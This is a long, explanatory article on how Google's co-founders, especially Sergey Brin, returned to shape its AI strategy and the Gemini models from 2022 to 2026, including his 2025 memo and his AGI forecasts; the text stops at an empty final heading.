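# Sergey Brin and Larry Page's return to Google's AI work after ChatGPT

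## Why did Google call Page and Brin back after ChatGPT?

Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in September 1998, while they were students at Stanford University. They helped run the company for two decades and gave up their management jobs in December 2019. Three years later, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, brought the founders into discussions about how Google should respond. Brin went on to work on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Page has played a smaller part, and outsiders know little about it.

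### The exit in 2019

Alphabet is the holding company that has owned Google since October 2015. Page was its chief executive and Brin its president until 3 December 2019, when Alphabet (2019) announced that both were leaving those roles immediately. Pichai, who had run Google since August 2015, also took charge of Alphabet. The founders kept their seats on Alphabet's board. Bergen (2019) noted in *Google Co-Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin Stepping Down at Alphabet* that they also remained major shareholders. They held most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each.

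In a letter accompanying the announcement, the two men compared themselves to proud parents, "offering advice and love, but not daily nagging". They also wrote that they planned to keep talking with Pichai regularly, especially on subjects they cared about. So the terms of their departure allowed for the kind of call Pichai made in 2022.

Page and Brin mostly stayed away for three years. Brin had planned to study physics in cafés, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work*. In a January 2023 New York Times report, syndicated in the Deccan Herald, two people familiar with the matter said the founders let Pichai run Google and Alphabet while they pursued projects such as flying-car start-ups and disaster relief. One person said that when they visited the Silicon Valley offices, it was mostly to check on Alphabet's experimental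 "moonshot" ventures.

### Google's position in late 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within five days, according to Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. ChatGPT caught Google unprepared, even though Google's own researchers had invented the Transformer, the neural-network design underlying it. In 2021 Google had also announced LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), a model trained to hold conversations, but it had offered LaMDA to only a small number of people, so the general public had no Google product comparable to ChatGPT.

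Why Google had held back is less clear. Large language models, the kind of system behind both chatbots, sometimes make false statements and reproduce racist or sexist attitudes, which had made companies wary of offering them to the public. In Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), the hosts of the New York Times podcast asked Pichai how much of the delay was about safety and how much was about the product. He replied that it was "tough to say". Casey Newton, one of the hosts, suggested a more commercial explanation, that a company has good reason to keep quiet about its own product when no rival has one on the market.

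Google also had a search business to protect, which The New York Times put at $149 billion and which depends on advertising. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to visit other websites or look at the ads around a list of links. Business writers call this the innovator's dilemma, in which an established firm struggles to adopt a new technology that may undercut its best product.

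Grant and Metz (2022) reported on 21 December, in *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business*, that Google's management had declared a "code red", which they likened to pulling the fire alarm. According to Hemmadi's (2022) summary of the coverage, in *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*, employees had raised concerns about ChatGPT at an all-hands meeting the week before, and an executive described the response to such systems as make or break for the company.

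Accounts differ on who declared the code red. The December report attributed it to management, and the January report attributed it to Pichai personally. When the podcast hosts raised it, Pichai laughed and said he had not issued one. He conceded that other people at Google had probably sent emails announcing a code red, and that he was asking teams to move with urgency.

### The meetings of December 2022

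The founders' involvement became public on 20 January 2023, when Grant (2023) reported in *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* that they had met several times with company executives the month before, at Pichai's invitation. According to two people who knew about the meetings but did not have permission to discuss them, Page and Brin reviewed Google's AI product strategy, approved plans and pitched ideas to add more chatbot features to the search engine, and advised the company's leaders.

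"Approved" is the strongest word in that account, but its meaning is unclear because neither founder held an executive post. They may have been voicing support as directors and large shareholders, or Pichai may have treated their consent as necessary before changing search. What Grant reported from the two anonymous sources is not enough to tell which.

For Google's plans the newspaper had better evidence, a slide presentation that it had reviewed, along with two people who knew of the plans. (Whether these were the same two people who described the meetings, the article does not specify.) Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products during 2023 and to demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features. Many of the products in the Deccan Herald text were not chatbots at all. They included:

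- Image Generation Studio, for creating and editing pictures
- a green-screen feature for YouTube and a wallpaper maker for the Pixel phone
- a tool that would summarise a video by generating a new one
- MakerSuite, with which other businesses could build AI prototypes in a web browser
- PaLM-Coder 2, for generating and completing computer code

Probably little of this was the founders' doing. Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of executives that included the research chief Jeff Dean and the chief legal officer Kent Walker, had already met to discuss the company's AI initiatives in the first half of December, less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Several of the items were new versions of things Google already had. The report gives no exact dates for the founders' meetings and doesn't credit either man with a particular product.

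### Faster reviews and a "lower bar"

The same presentation listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the primary risks. For the demonstration of chatbot search, Google's priorities were getting facts right, ensuring safety and getting rid of misinformation. For other upcoming products, the company had what the newspaper called "a lower bar" and would try to curb hate and toxicity, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. For example, it meant to block certain words to avoid hate speech, and to minimise other potential problems.

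*Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a further passage that is missing from the syndicated text. According to this passage, Pichai had tried to speed up product approvals. Google had set up a fast-track process called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve upcoming AI products more quickly. The company would also find ways for teams developing AI to conduct their own reviews, and it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing the technology.

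"Recalibrate" could mean accepting more risk or less. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that it obviously meant "increase", called this disappointing, and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models grew more powerful. As a competitor, Altman had every reason to criticize Google, but his reading is hard to avoid because Google set a lower bar for most of the new products in the same slides.

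Two months later, on Hard Fork, Pichai described the change as clearing bottlenecks in a big company and called Google's commitment to privacy and safety unwavering. He did not dispute that the Green Lane existed. He also pointed to Bard, the chatbot Google had released that March. He said it ran on a small version of LaMDA because the company wanted to be sure it could handle a more capable model before releasing one, and he compared it to a "souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars. Bard is fair evidence that Google had not abandoned caution, but it is weak evidence about the 20 or so other products.

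The newspaper attributed the faster reviews to Pichai and took the language about risk from the presentation. In its account of the December meetings, Page and Brin discussed product strategy and search, but it does not connect them with the Green Lane or the lower bar.

### What "called back" meant

Some retellings exaggerated the episode. Techzine's *Google asks founders for help on dealing with ChatGPT* reported that Google was supposedly flying the two men in to meet its management, a detail that does not appear in the syndicated report. Pichai asked Page and Brin for advice. They took no post, Pichai remained chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and the formal arrangement of 2019 did not change.

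Pichai has confirmed the core of the story on the record, so it is better supported than much of what reporters have written about the founders since. He told the podcast that he had called and spoken to them and had "a few meetings with them". He added that both were very active as board members and had always told him to call whenever he needed to. The account of what happened in the meetings, including the approvals and the pitches, still relies on the two anonymous sources.

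Pichai had a large staff of AI researchers and executives to consult, but he explained that he and the founders had been talking about AI for about as long as they could remember. He recalled standing with them in a Google lab in about 2012, with Dean and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, looking at early signs that a network could recognise images of cats. Page's interest went back further. Vic Gundotra, a former senior vice president, recalled that when he showed Page a new Gmail feature around 2008, Page asked why it could not write the email automatically. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the London AI laboratory DeepMind, said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) that Page was also behind Google's purchase of the laboratory in 2014.

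There may also have been a more practical reason. Putting a chatbot into search meant changing the source of Google's profits, and a hired chief executive can do that more safely with the support of the company's most powerful shareholders. This is an inference, as Pichai spoke on the podcast only of excitement and long acquaintance.

### Brin's request for LaMDA

Brin went beyond giving advice four days after the New York Times report. On 24 January 2023 he asked for access to the data that trained LaMDA, apparently his first such request in years, according to Business Insider's *Sergey Brin appears to make first request in years* (2023), which relied on a Forbes report based on screenshots.

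Slashdot's *Back At Google Again* reproduces part of the Forbes story. Brin filed a "changelist", a proposed change to Google's code that colleagues review. It altered two lines of a configuration file to add his username. A person who had seen the request told Forbes that several dozen engineers had marked it "looks good to me", including some from outside the team who seemingly just wanted to say they had reviewed the co-founder's code.

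The edit was a request for permission to look inside the model, not a change to it. A director who only wanted strategy briefings would hardly have needed that access. By the end of March, Pichai had told Hard Fork that Brin had been "hanging out with our engineers for a while now" and would probably call the technology the most exciting thing he had seen in his lifetime. Brin later worked on Gemini.

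### Page's part since 2023

There is no similar record of Page's involvement. When the podcast hosts asked Pichai about reports that both founders were hands-on again, he said both were active on the board but mentioned only Brin as spending time with engineers. An August 2023 article, copied on The Verge Today, noted numerous media reports that both men were back in the building and advising on AI, but identified Brin as the one who came in several times a week to work on Gemini. Page's known work outside Google was still with his flying-car companies, and how he divided his time between them and Alphabet is unknown.

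Hassabis is the best-placed witness to have spoken about Page since then. He was chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, when Fortune published its interview with him in February 2026. (By August he was its chair, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026).) When the interviewer remarked that the founders, "at least Sergey", seemed to be involved again, Hassabis replied that Page was too, but in a different way. He said Page was involved "more strategically", while Brin had been "in the weeds, programming away on things like Gemini".

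Hassabis gave no example of what he meant by "more strategically", which could cover anything from regular conversations about research direction to a board member's ordinary duties. He was in a position to know, but he was also talking in public about a director and major shareholder of the company that employed him, so warmth was to be expected. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, went a good deal further in writing up the interview for Fortune, describing both founders as "actively driving a resurgence" and making a "hands-on return". Hassabis's words support that description of Brin, but they support only some kind of involvement by Page, since Hassabis linked him to no particular project, meeting or decision.

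When Google reorganised its AI leadership in August 2026, Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) described Brin as working to motivate staff, much as he had after ChatGPT's launch. Page's own role is unclear, and he has long avoided the press. The August 2023 article in The Verge Today noted that he had no social media presence either.

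## What has Brin done on Gemini since 2023, and how much power does he have?

Most of the detail about Brin's work on Gemini comes from colleagues who spoke anonymously. In 2023 he visited regularly and discussed research with staff. By 2026 people inside Google described him as one of the most influential voices in its AI strategy, although he still had no executive job.

### Back in the office, 2023 to 2025

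During 2023 Brin was coming in to Google three or four times a week, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Quiroz-Gutierrez summarises. He worked with researchers, held weekly discussions with employees about new AI research and took part in some personnel decisions, such as hiring. The hiring is the clearest sign of his influence, since company directors don't normally help choose individual researchers. He did this without a salary. "Actually, I don't get paid," he told a gathering of AI entrepreneurs that year, in an exchange reproduced by The Verge Today.

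Google's first Gemini paper, published in December 2023, lists Brin among hundreds of contributors. The credit confirms that he took part but doesn't show how much he did.

In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after users found it was producing historically inaccurate ones. The next month Brin said publicly that Google had messed up, and he blamed a lack of thorough testing. The failure may have strengthened Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind. In *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, Constantin (2026) relates an account in which Hassabis demanded more control after the failure and got it. Later in 2024 Google rehired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, reportedly with Brin's help, and Shazeer became a co-lead of Gemini.

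Brin told Stanford students in December 2025 that in retirement he had felt himself "kind of not being sharp". When Google began letting small numbers of employees back into its offices after the pandemic closures, he went in too, and he put his efforts into what became Gemini. He called the work a rewarding "technical creative outlet". By his account, then, he came back at least partly for his own sake, which doesn't quite fit the picture of a founder summoned in an emergency. Both could be true if the reopening brought him in and ChatGPT gave him something urgent to do.

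### The push on coding in 2026

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and briefly overtook its competitors, but new models from OpenAI and Anthropic soon put it behind again. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a particularly powerful model, and Brin addressed hundreds of employees at a town hall, urging Google DeepMind to move faster. Reuters reported the speech in August, citing one person familiar with his remarks. That person and a second source said Brin had spent recent months urging key AI staff to go "all in" on Gemini.

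Brin was especially concerned about coding. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April that Google DeepMind had formed a "strike team" of researchers and engineers to improve its coding models. One source told the site that Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, were directly involved, according to Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*. The team was to focus more on models that could write code for Google's own use, which meant training them on Google's code.

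Brin also wrote in a memo to DeepMind employees that Gemini engineers "must be forced to use internal agents" for complex, multistep tasks, as quoted in The Verge's *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic*. (An agent here is a model that carries out a series of steps on its own, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors.) Longport's *Anthropic Closes In* helps to explain his tone. It reported that Claude was writing nearly 100% of Anthropic's code, while AI was writing about 50% of Google's. Companies count AI-written code in different ways, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) described Google's leaders as anxious and reported that the company was trying to unite some of its coding projects.

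A DeepMind engineer who spoke to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, said Google fell behind in the summer of 2025 because it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while rivals were working on coding and agents. Two of Reuters' sources said that shortages of computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had also left coding with too few resources. Brin was already working on Gemini that summer, but it is unclear whether he had argued for coding earlier or had shared the misjudgement.

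Despite the April push, Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was delayed. Google unveiled it in May and promised to release it in June, but missed that target and another in mid-July. By August the delay had reached two months. Two people told Reuters that Google had held the model back because internal tests showed it still lagging rivals in areas such as coding. The delay is a poor result for a campaign to move faster, but it may not be a fair test, since Brin gave his speech only about a month before Google unveiled the model.

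### Recursive self-improvement

Brin seems to have wanted better coding models as a step toward recursive self-improvement, as well as for their commercial value. A model that can write and test software can do part of the work of building its successor, which may then be able to do more of it. The Verge wrote that Brin "apparently" saw catching up on coding as a step toward AI that can improve itself, and Longport wrote that he had explicitly linked the two. Both were summarising The Information's report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

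The claim that Brin also steered resources toward recursive self-improvement comes from one unnamed person, whom Reuters described as knowledgeable about his efforts. This person said Brin had used his implicit power as co-founder to push resources toward specific areas, such as recursive self-improvement. Reuters published no figures for chips or staff and named no project. Google declined to answer questions about Brin's recent involvement. The memo makes the claim more plausible, because someone who holds that view of coding would probably want to fund the work, but it doesn't confirm that any resources moved.

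Reuters also defined the term strictly, as the point at which the technology can improve without human intervention. Google had not reached that point in 2026. In October Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up the lab's progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate.

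Kavukcuoglu, who by then was running the lab, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements don't quite contradict each other if he meant only that AI helps to build the next AI. AI could be doing a growing share of the research while overall progress stays on its old trend, perhaps because each new gain takes more work than the last. The October statement deserves more weight because it was based on measurements. It gives little sign that any bet Brin made on self-improving AI had succeeded by then.

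### The reshuffle of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google announced new leadership for its AI division and published the messages to staff as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and nobody took over the title of chief executive.

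Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, left the same day after 27 years. He and three colleagues were founding Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean and one of those colleagues, Oriol Vinyals, had been original technical co-leads of Gemini. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply it with computing power. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on the news.

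In practice Kavukcuoglu already had much of the job. Five people told Reuters he had begun overseeing model development more than a year earlier, and two said Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to deputies shortly after starting it in 2023. In 2025 Pichai had also made Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect, and Kavukcuoglu had moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. One source said he had Brin's backing. The August changes removed Hassabis from the chain of command above him. A Google spokesperson said Kavukcuoglu would now have the final say on major decisions for DeepMind.

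The Financial Times, which spoke to a dozen people familiar with Google, presented the changes as a victory for Brin. The overhaul "cements the returning influence" of the co-founder and shifts control of AI from London to Silicon Valley, according to the article's opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside*. The newspaper's sources said the change had been planned for months and that senior figures were disappointed by how little attention Hassabis paid to the commercial side of AI. One source of friction was his decision to make AlphaFold freely available, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *外媒：谷歌人事大调整旨在权力转移 AI控制权交还创始人布林* (2026). AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize but earned Google little money relative to the investment.

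Pichai told staff that Google had to accelerate all its work and stay focused on the frontier of AI, and that the changes would maintain its momentum. Hassabis wrote that handing over operations would give him "time and space to focus on the big picture". Google disputed that power was moving to California, and a spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis and much of DeepMind's leadership would remain in London.

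People sympathetic to Hassabis tell the story differently. A friend said he was relieved and excited, according to *谷歌AI重组* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心. He would not have to move to the United States, would keep considerable influence, and could give more time to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he founded. *诺贝尔奖得主让位，联合创始人布林复出*, by 鲍, reports that a person close to Google rejected the talk of tension and pointed out that Hassabis had led the original launch of Gemini.

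These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Hassabis may well have been glad to give up work he had been delegating for years, and his superiors may have been glad to let him. The Financial Times is convincing about who gained. Kavukcuoglu had Brin's support and now runs the lab without a superior in London, so his rise also strengthened Brin's position. It is less clear whether Brin brought the change about. The accounts do not show him taking part in the decision to replace Hassabis, and Pichai, who announced it, had his own commercial reasons for wanting closer control of Gemini.

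### How his influence works

In September 2026 Business Insider described Brin's working arrangements, based on interviews with eight current and former employees. According to *Fundador do Google retorna à empresa para tentar "salvar" o Gemini* (Fischer, 2026), Brin had turned a microkitchen, an office snack area, into an improvised command centre in the Gradient Canopy building in Mountain View. He and important members of the Gemini team, including Kavukcuoglu, had desks there, and Google had put teams working on Gemini's coding abilities nearby.

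Sitting next to Kavukcuoglu matters because Brin has often worked through him. When Brin wanted AI chips for a team, a researcher hired or an employee moved to another department, he messaged Kavukcuoglu, according to The Information's 2025 profile of Kavukcuoglu, *How Google’s New AI Architect Plans to Spread Gemini Everywhere*. The profile was based on interviews with nine current and former employees who had worked directly with Kavukcuoglu. Google uses its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units, to train models, run its consumer products and serve cloud customers. They are scarce, and a team that cannot get enough of them has to run fewer or smaller experiments. A person who can get chips moved therefore has a good deal of say over which research happens.

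Business Insider's sources likewise said Brin's influence had grown partly because he could cut through the bureaucracy of a company of about 200,000 people and secure vital resources. In his February 2026 interview, Hassabis called the founders' return "fantastic" on the record. Lichtenberg paraphrased him as crediting it with helping to ensure that Google committed the resources needed to train its largest models.

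Brin formally has none of this authority. He holds no executive post, and he is one member of a board that is supposed to oversee management, not run the laboratory. People listen to him anyway because of his shares. He and Page together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes through their Class B shares, so the other shareholders cannot outvote them when they agree. Neither man has a majority alone, so Brin would need Page or a large bloc of outside investors to win a contested vote, which makes Page important even if he never visits the Gemini team.

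Shareholders elect directors and vote on certain corporate questions, but they don't decide which research teams get chips, so Brin's votes affect his daily work only indirectly. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, who answers to a board that includes both founders. An executive who refuses a request from Brin is refusing someone who, with Page, has enough votes to replace that board. This is probably close to what Reuters' source meant by "implicit power". Brin can also persuade people because he helped invent Google's search engine and is there in person.

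Some staff liked having him there. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Brin was "incredibly hands-on", and could not recall seeing Hassabis walk around the Gemini area. A former employee called Hassabis "known but not seen". Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office, where he is based, and regularly visited Mountain View. The comparison is a little unfair to Hassabis, who ran the whole laboratory from another continent, while Brin could concentrate on the one project that interested him.

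The arrangement weakens accountability. If Kavukcuoglu moves chips from one team to another because Brin asked, he is still formally responsible to Pichai for the result, but outsiders can't tell whose judgement it was. There is little evidence about how often Brin gets his way, or what happens when Kavukcuoglu or Pichai disagrees with him.

### Did his return make Gemini better?

Gemini improved a great deal after Brin came back. Google had no public chatbot when ChatGPT appeared, and three years later Gemini 3 led OpenAI to declare a code red of its own. But hundreds of people built Gemini, and Google had already merged its two main AI laboratories and redirected much of the company toward the project. The Information's 2025 profile partly credited Kavukcuoglu for the turnaround. At Stanford, Brin attributed Google's advantage to its years of neural-network research, its custom chips and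 its data centres. "Very few have that scale," he said. Google would have had most of those assets even if he had not returned.

By most accounts Brin became more involved in 2026, yet Gemini fell behind, which makes it harder to credit him with the success of Gemini 3. In August Micah Hill-Smith, the head of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model ranked below models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on the firm's index. In one week in June, Google had lost Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic. Employees attributed the departures to rivals' aggressive offers, the chance of getting rich from shares in companies about to go public, and frustration at being behind. These problems are not obviously Brin's fault, and he may have become more involved because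 Gemini was in trouble.

Google recovered in autumn 2026, when it released Gemini 4, and Artificial Analysis ranked one version, Gemini 4 Carbon, first on its index. The August reshuffle can explain only a small part of the recovery, because Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 before Kavukcuoglu formally took charge, and Hassabis praised the unreleased model by name in his note to staff.

Brin's campaign on coding more plausibly contributed to Gemini 4's success, since it began months before the release and addressed a weakness that Google itself acknowledged. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind credited the above-trend score of another version, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment, which colleagues describe Brin as good at obtaining. But Pichai had told Wall Street analysts in July that Google would keep expanding its infrastructure to relieve the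 shortage of chips, and Google had the money and a failing flagship, so it would probably have put more computing power into the next model anyway. Brin may have got the chips to the right teams sooner, but the public evidence doesn't support crediting him with much more of Gemini 4's success.

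## What did Brin's 2025 memo ask for, and when does he expect AGI?

On 26 February 2025, Brin wrote to the employees working on Gemini that "the final race to AGI is afoot". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. Three months later, he predicted on stage that AGI would arrive before 2030.

### What he asked staff to do

The New York Times reported the memo first, and most of the coverage was about working hours. Brin recommended being in the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity" (Ma, 2025, *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*). He warned that people who worked much longer could burn out. He also criticised the few who "put in the bare minimum to get by", calling them unproductive and demoralising to everyone else.

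Brin's memo was advice to hundreds of people in Google DeepMind, not to the whole company. Google's official policy remained at least three office days a week, though the company said some teams would have to come in more often. It would not tell Fortune which ones. TechSpot overstated the memo by reporting that employees should work "no fewer than 60 hours". Brin based the 60-hour figure on his own experience and cited no data.

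The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* contains the fullest text of the memo, and the passages the Times quoted match it apart from small edits. Brin discussed code first and working hours later. "AGI will happen with takeoff, when the AI improves itself," he wrote. He expected this to need a lot of human help at first, so he thought the models' coding ability mattered most. The models had to work well on Google's own code, and Google's staff had to become the world's most efficient programmers and AI scientists by using Google's own AI.

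This is evidence that Brin saw the importance of coding before Google fell behind. He put it at the top of his list months before the summer of 2025, when, according to the DeepMind engineer who spoke to Nolan, Google was preoccupied with search and chat. Either he didn't press the point hard enough or he couldn't get his way, and both suggest he had less power over Gemini in 2025 than people described in 2026.

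Much of the rest was about engineering habits. Brin wanted simple methods, such as prompting an existing model instead of training a separate one for each use. He complained about waiting 20 minutes to run a little code. He also wanted staff to try many ideas in small experiments and scale up the ones that worked, because teams that worked only at large scale tended to make minor adjustments and tune their models to the tests.

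At the end of the memo, Brin said Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds". By punts he presumably meant refusals or evasive answers. He said Google could not "keep building nanny products" and had to trust its users. The Verge took the passage as a push to remove Gemini's guardrails. Brin clearly wanted fewer restrictions, but he did not say which ones to drop, and letting Gemini discuss an election is very different from letting it help someone build a weapon.

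### Is 60 hours a sweet spot?

Brin didn't specify whether the "sweet spot of productivity" is the working week in which a person gets the most done in total or the one in which they get the most done per hour, though a company racing its rivals would mainly care about the total.

A researcher produces more in a 60-hour week than in a 40-hour week only if their average hourly output stays above two thirds of its 40-hour level. Someone who averages 10 units an hour in a 40-hour week produces 400, and would have to average more than 6.67 an hour to beat that in 60. The extra 20 hours can be quite unproductive and still help, as long as fatigue doesn't reduce output in the other 40 by more than the extra hours add.

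Some of the most detailed evidence comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) analysed 122 weekly observations of four groups of workers, about 210 people, at a large factory in the Midlands. Most were women, doing jobs such as machining parts for shell fuzes. Munitions factories paid most of their workers by the piece, so they kept good records of output. The average working week ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours.

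Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week, then more slowly, and peaked at about 63. Workers produced about as much in 56 hours as in 70.

These results support Brin more than one might expect. If output rises in exact proportion to hours worked up to 49 hours a week, then curves smoothly to a peak at 63, a munitions worker would produce about 39% more in 60 hours than in 40. Average output per hour would fall by only about 7%, and it would have to fall by a third to cancel the gain. But going from 55 hours to 60 would raise output by less than 4%. The calculation is rough, and other curves that Pencavel fitted to the same data peaked at 64 and 67 hours.

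Working on Sunday also cut the week's output by about 10% when total hours were held constant. Pencavel estimated that 48 hours over six days yielded slightly more than 70 hours over seven. Brin's 60 hours would mean 12-hour days for someone who kept the weekend free. In the munitions records, women on 12-hour shifts, with about ten and a half hours of actual work, produced less per hour late in the shift but still added to the total. In a follow-up, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), Pencavel argued that long weeks can leave too little time to recover and so harm later work. A 60-hour week might therefore help a team before a deadline but hurt it if kept up all year.

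It is unclear how much of this applies to AI researchers. Unlike a machinist whose fatigue means fewer fuzes, a tired researcher can misread an experiment and send colleagues in the wrong direction for weeks. Pencavel cautioned that the relationship varies between workers and kinds of work. He also thought his figures might understate fatigue, because sick workers dropped out of the data and wartime workers may have pushed themselves unusually hard.

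A survey from the early 1950s at least concerned scientists. *Some Correlates of Technical and Scientific Productivity*, by Van Zelst and Kerr, examined a dozen variables that might be related to creative output. According to a summary quoted in the LessWrong post *How long can people be productive in time period*, they compared their colleagues' hours in the office with the number of articles each had written. Output peaked at 10 to 20 hours a week, and people who spent 35 hours there were half as productive as those who spent 20. lpetrich, summarising the survey on another forum, also reports a smaller peak at 50 hours and very low output at 60.

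That is weak evidence against Brin's recommendation. Hours in the office exclude work done elsewhere, and a scientist with heavy administrative duties might spend long days there and publish little for that reason. Article counts are also a poor measure of the work of a large team training one model. Times Higher Education's *How many hours a week should academics work?* (2016) described the research on academics as patchy and found little evidence that long hours led to better results. Brin could be right about some of his staff, but he had no good basis for recommending the same number of hours to hundreds of them.

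The evidence on health is stronger. The World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization commissioned reviews that pooled studies of heart disease and stroke. The heart disease review, *The effect of exposure to long working hours on ischaemic heart disease*, compared people working 41–48, 49–54 and 55 or more hours a week with people working 35–40. *Working hours and cardiovascular disease* reports that those working 55 hours or more had a 17% higher risk of heart disease and a 35% higher risk of stroke.

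The two organisations then combined these ratios with estimates of how many people work such hours in each country. *Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke* estimated that 488 million people worked those hours in 2016 and that doing so caused 745,194 deaths, or 4.9% of all deaths from the two causes. Studies of this kind can't fully separate the effect of long hours from other characteristics of the people who work them. The burden also fell more heavily on older people, and a healthy 30-year-old engineer has such a low risk of stroke that a 35% increase is still small in absolute terms. But Brin warned about burnout only above 60 hours, and the WHO and ILO's highest-risk group starts at 55.

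### Critics and defenders

Some Google employees pointed out to The Verge that Brin was recommending 12-hour days after he and Page had arguably left the company without direction in 2019, just before the AI boom. Ethan Evans, a retired Amazon vice president whose post TechSpot reproduced, wrote that his wealth had put him out of touch with many common struggles and that more senior executives were often worse. Futurism called the memo a "heavy-handed suggestion", noting that Google had laid off more than 13,000 people in recent years and that critics had accused it of rating employees' performance unfairly. Futurism's complaint is the most serious, because employees who fear for their jobs may not feel free to ignore advice from a co-founder with Brin's voting power, whatever the official policy.

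Others thought he had been too gentle. Marcelo P. Lima asked on social media why Pichai had not already fired the people doing the minimum. Narayana Murthy, a co-founder of the Indian technology company Infosys, had called for 70-hour weeks. A more persuasive defence is that Brin was writing to a small group of researchers at what he believed was a decisive moment, and most of his advice was about working faster and more simply. If he was right about the race, which depends on how close AGI was, a few months of extra output could matter a great deal.

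### The forecast at Google I/O

Asked at Google I/O on 20 May 2025 whether AGI would come before or after 2030, Brin chose before, though he complained that the question put it "on that fine line". Hassabis said just after. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz was interviewing Hassabis at the event, the company's annual developer conference, and Brin made an unannounced appearance. Kantrowitz later published the interview as *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics* (2025).

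Brin and Hassabis joked about it, with Brin saying that he could ask for AGI and Hassabis had to deliver it. Neither gave a probability, so treating the exchange as a careful forecast would be a mistake. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Hassabis had said earlier in the conversation that AGI was about five to ten years away, which fits his answer.

For Hassabis, AGI would have to match the full range of what the human brain has achieved, including the work of Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie. He considered matching a typical person an important but separate milestone. AGI would also have to be consistent. He said anyone could find an obvious flaw in the chatbots of 2025 within minutes, whereas a team of experts should need a couple of months to find one in an AGI.

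Brin did not define AGI that day beyond calling it a spectrum. But he had written in February that it would come when AI improved itself, so he and Hassabis may have been predicting dates for different events.

Brin and Hassabis mostly agreed about how to reach AGI. Hassabis wanted to push existing techniques as far as they would go, with more data and computing power, while looking for new ones. He thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, and said AI still could not propose a new mathematical conjecture or a new theory in physics. Brin guessed that better algorithms would matter more than better hardware. He pointed to simulations of bodies moving under gravity, where he said better algorithms had contributed more than faster computers.

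Both men were encouraged by "thinking" models, which do extra computation before answering. Hassabis cited DeepMind's older programs for chess and Go, which played at roughly master level without searching ahead. With search, their Elo ratings, which are based on game results, rose by more than 600 points, putting them far beyond any human champion. Brin recalled that matching this through training alone would have taken about 5,000 times as much training. But games have fixed rules, and Hassabis acknowledged that errors in a model of the real world can build up over a long plan.

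Brin also told the audience that "we fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI". He supposed one company or country would get there first and others would probably follow. VentureBeat's *At Google I/O, Sergey Brin makes surprise appearance* contrasted his competitive focus with Hassabis's scientific one. The contrast is a little unfair, because Brin denied in the same answer that he had returned because of the race and said the science excited him.

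### What they said in 2026

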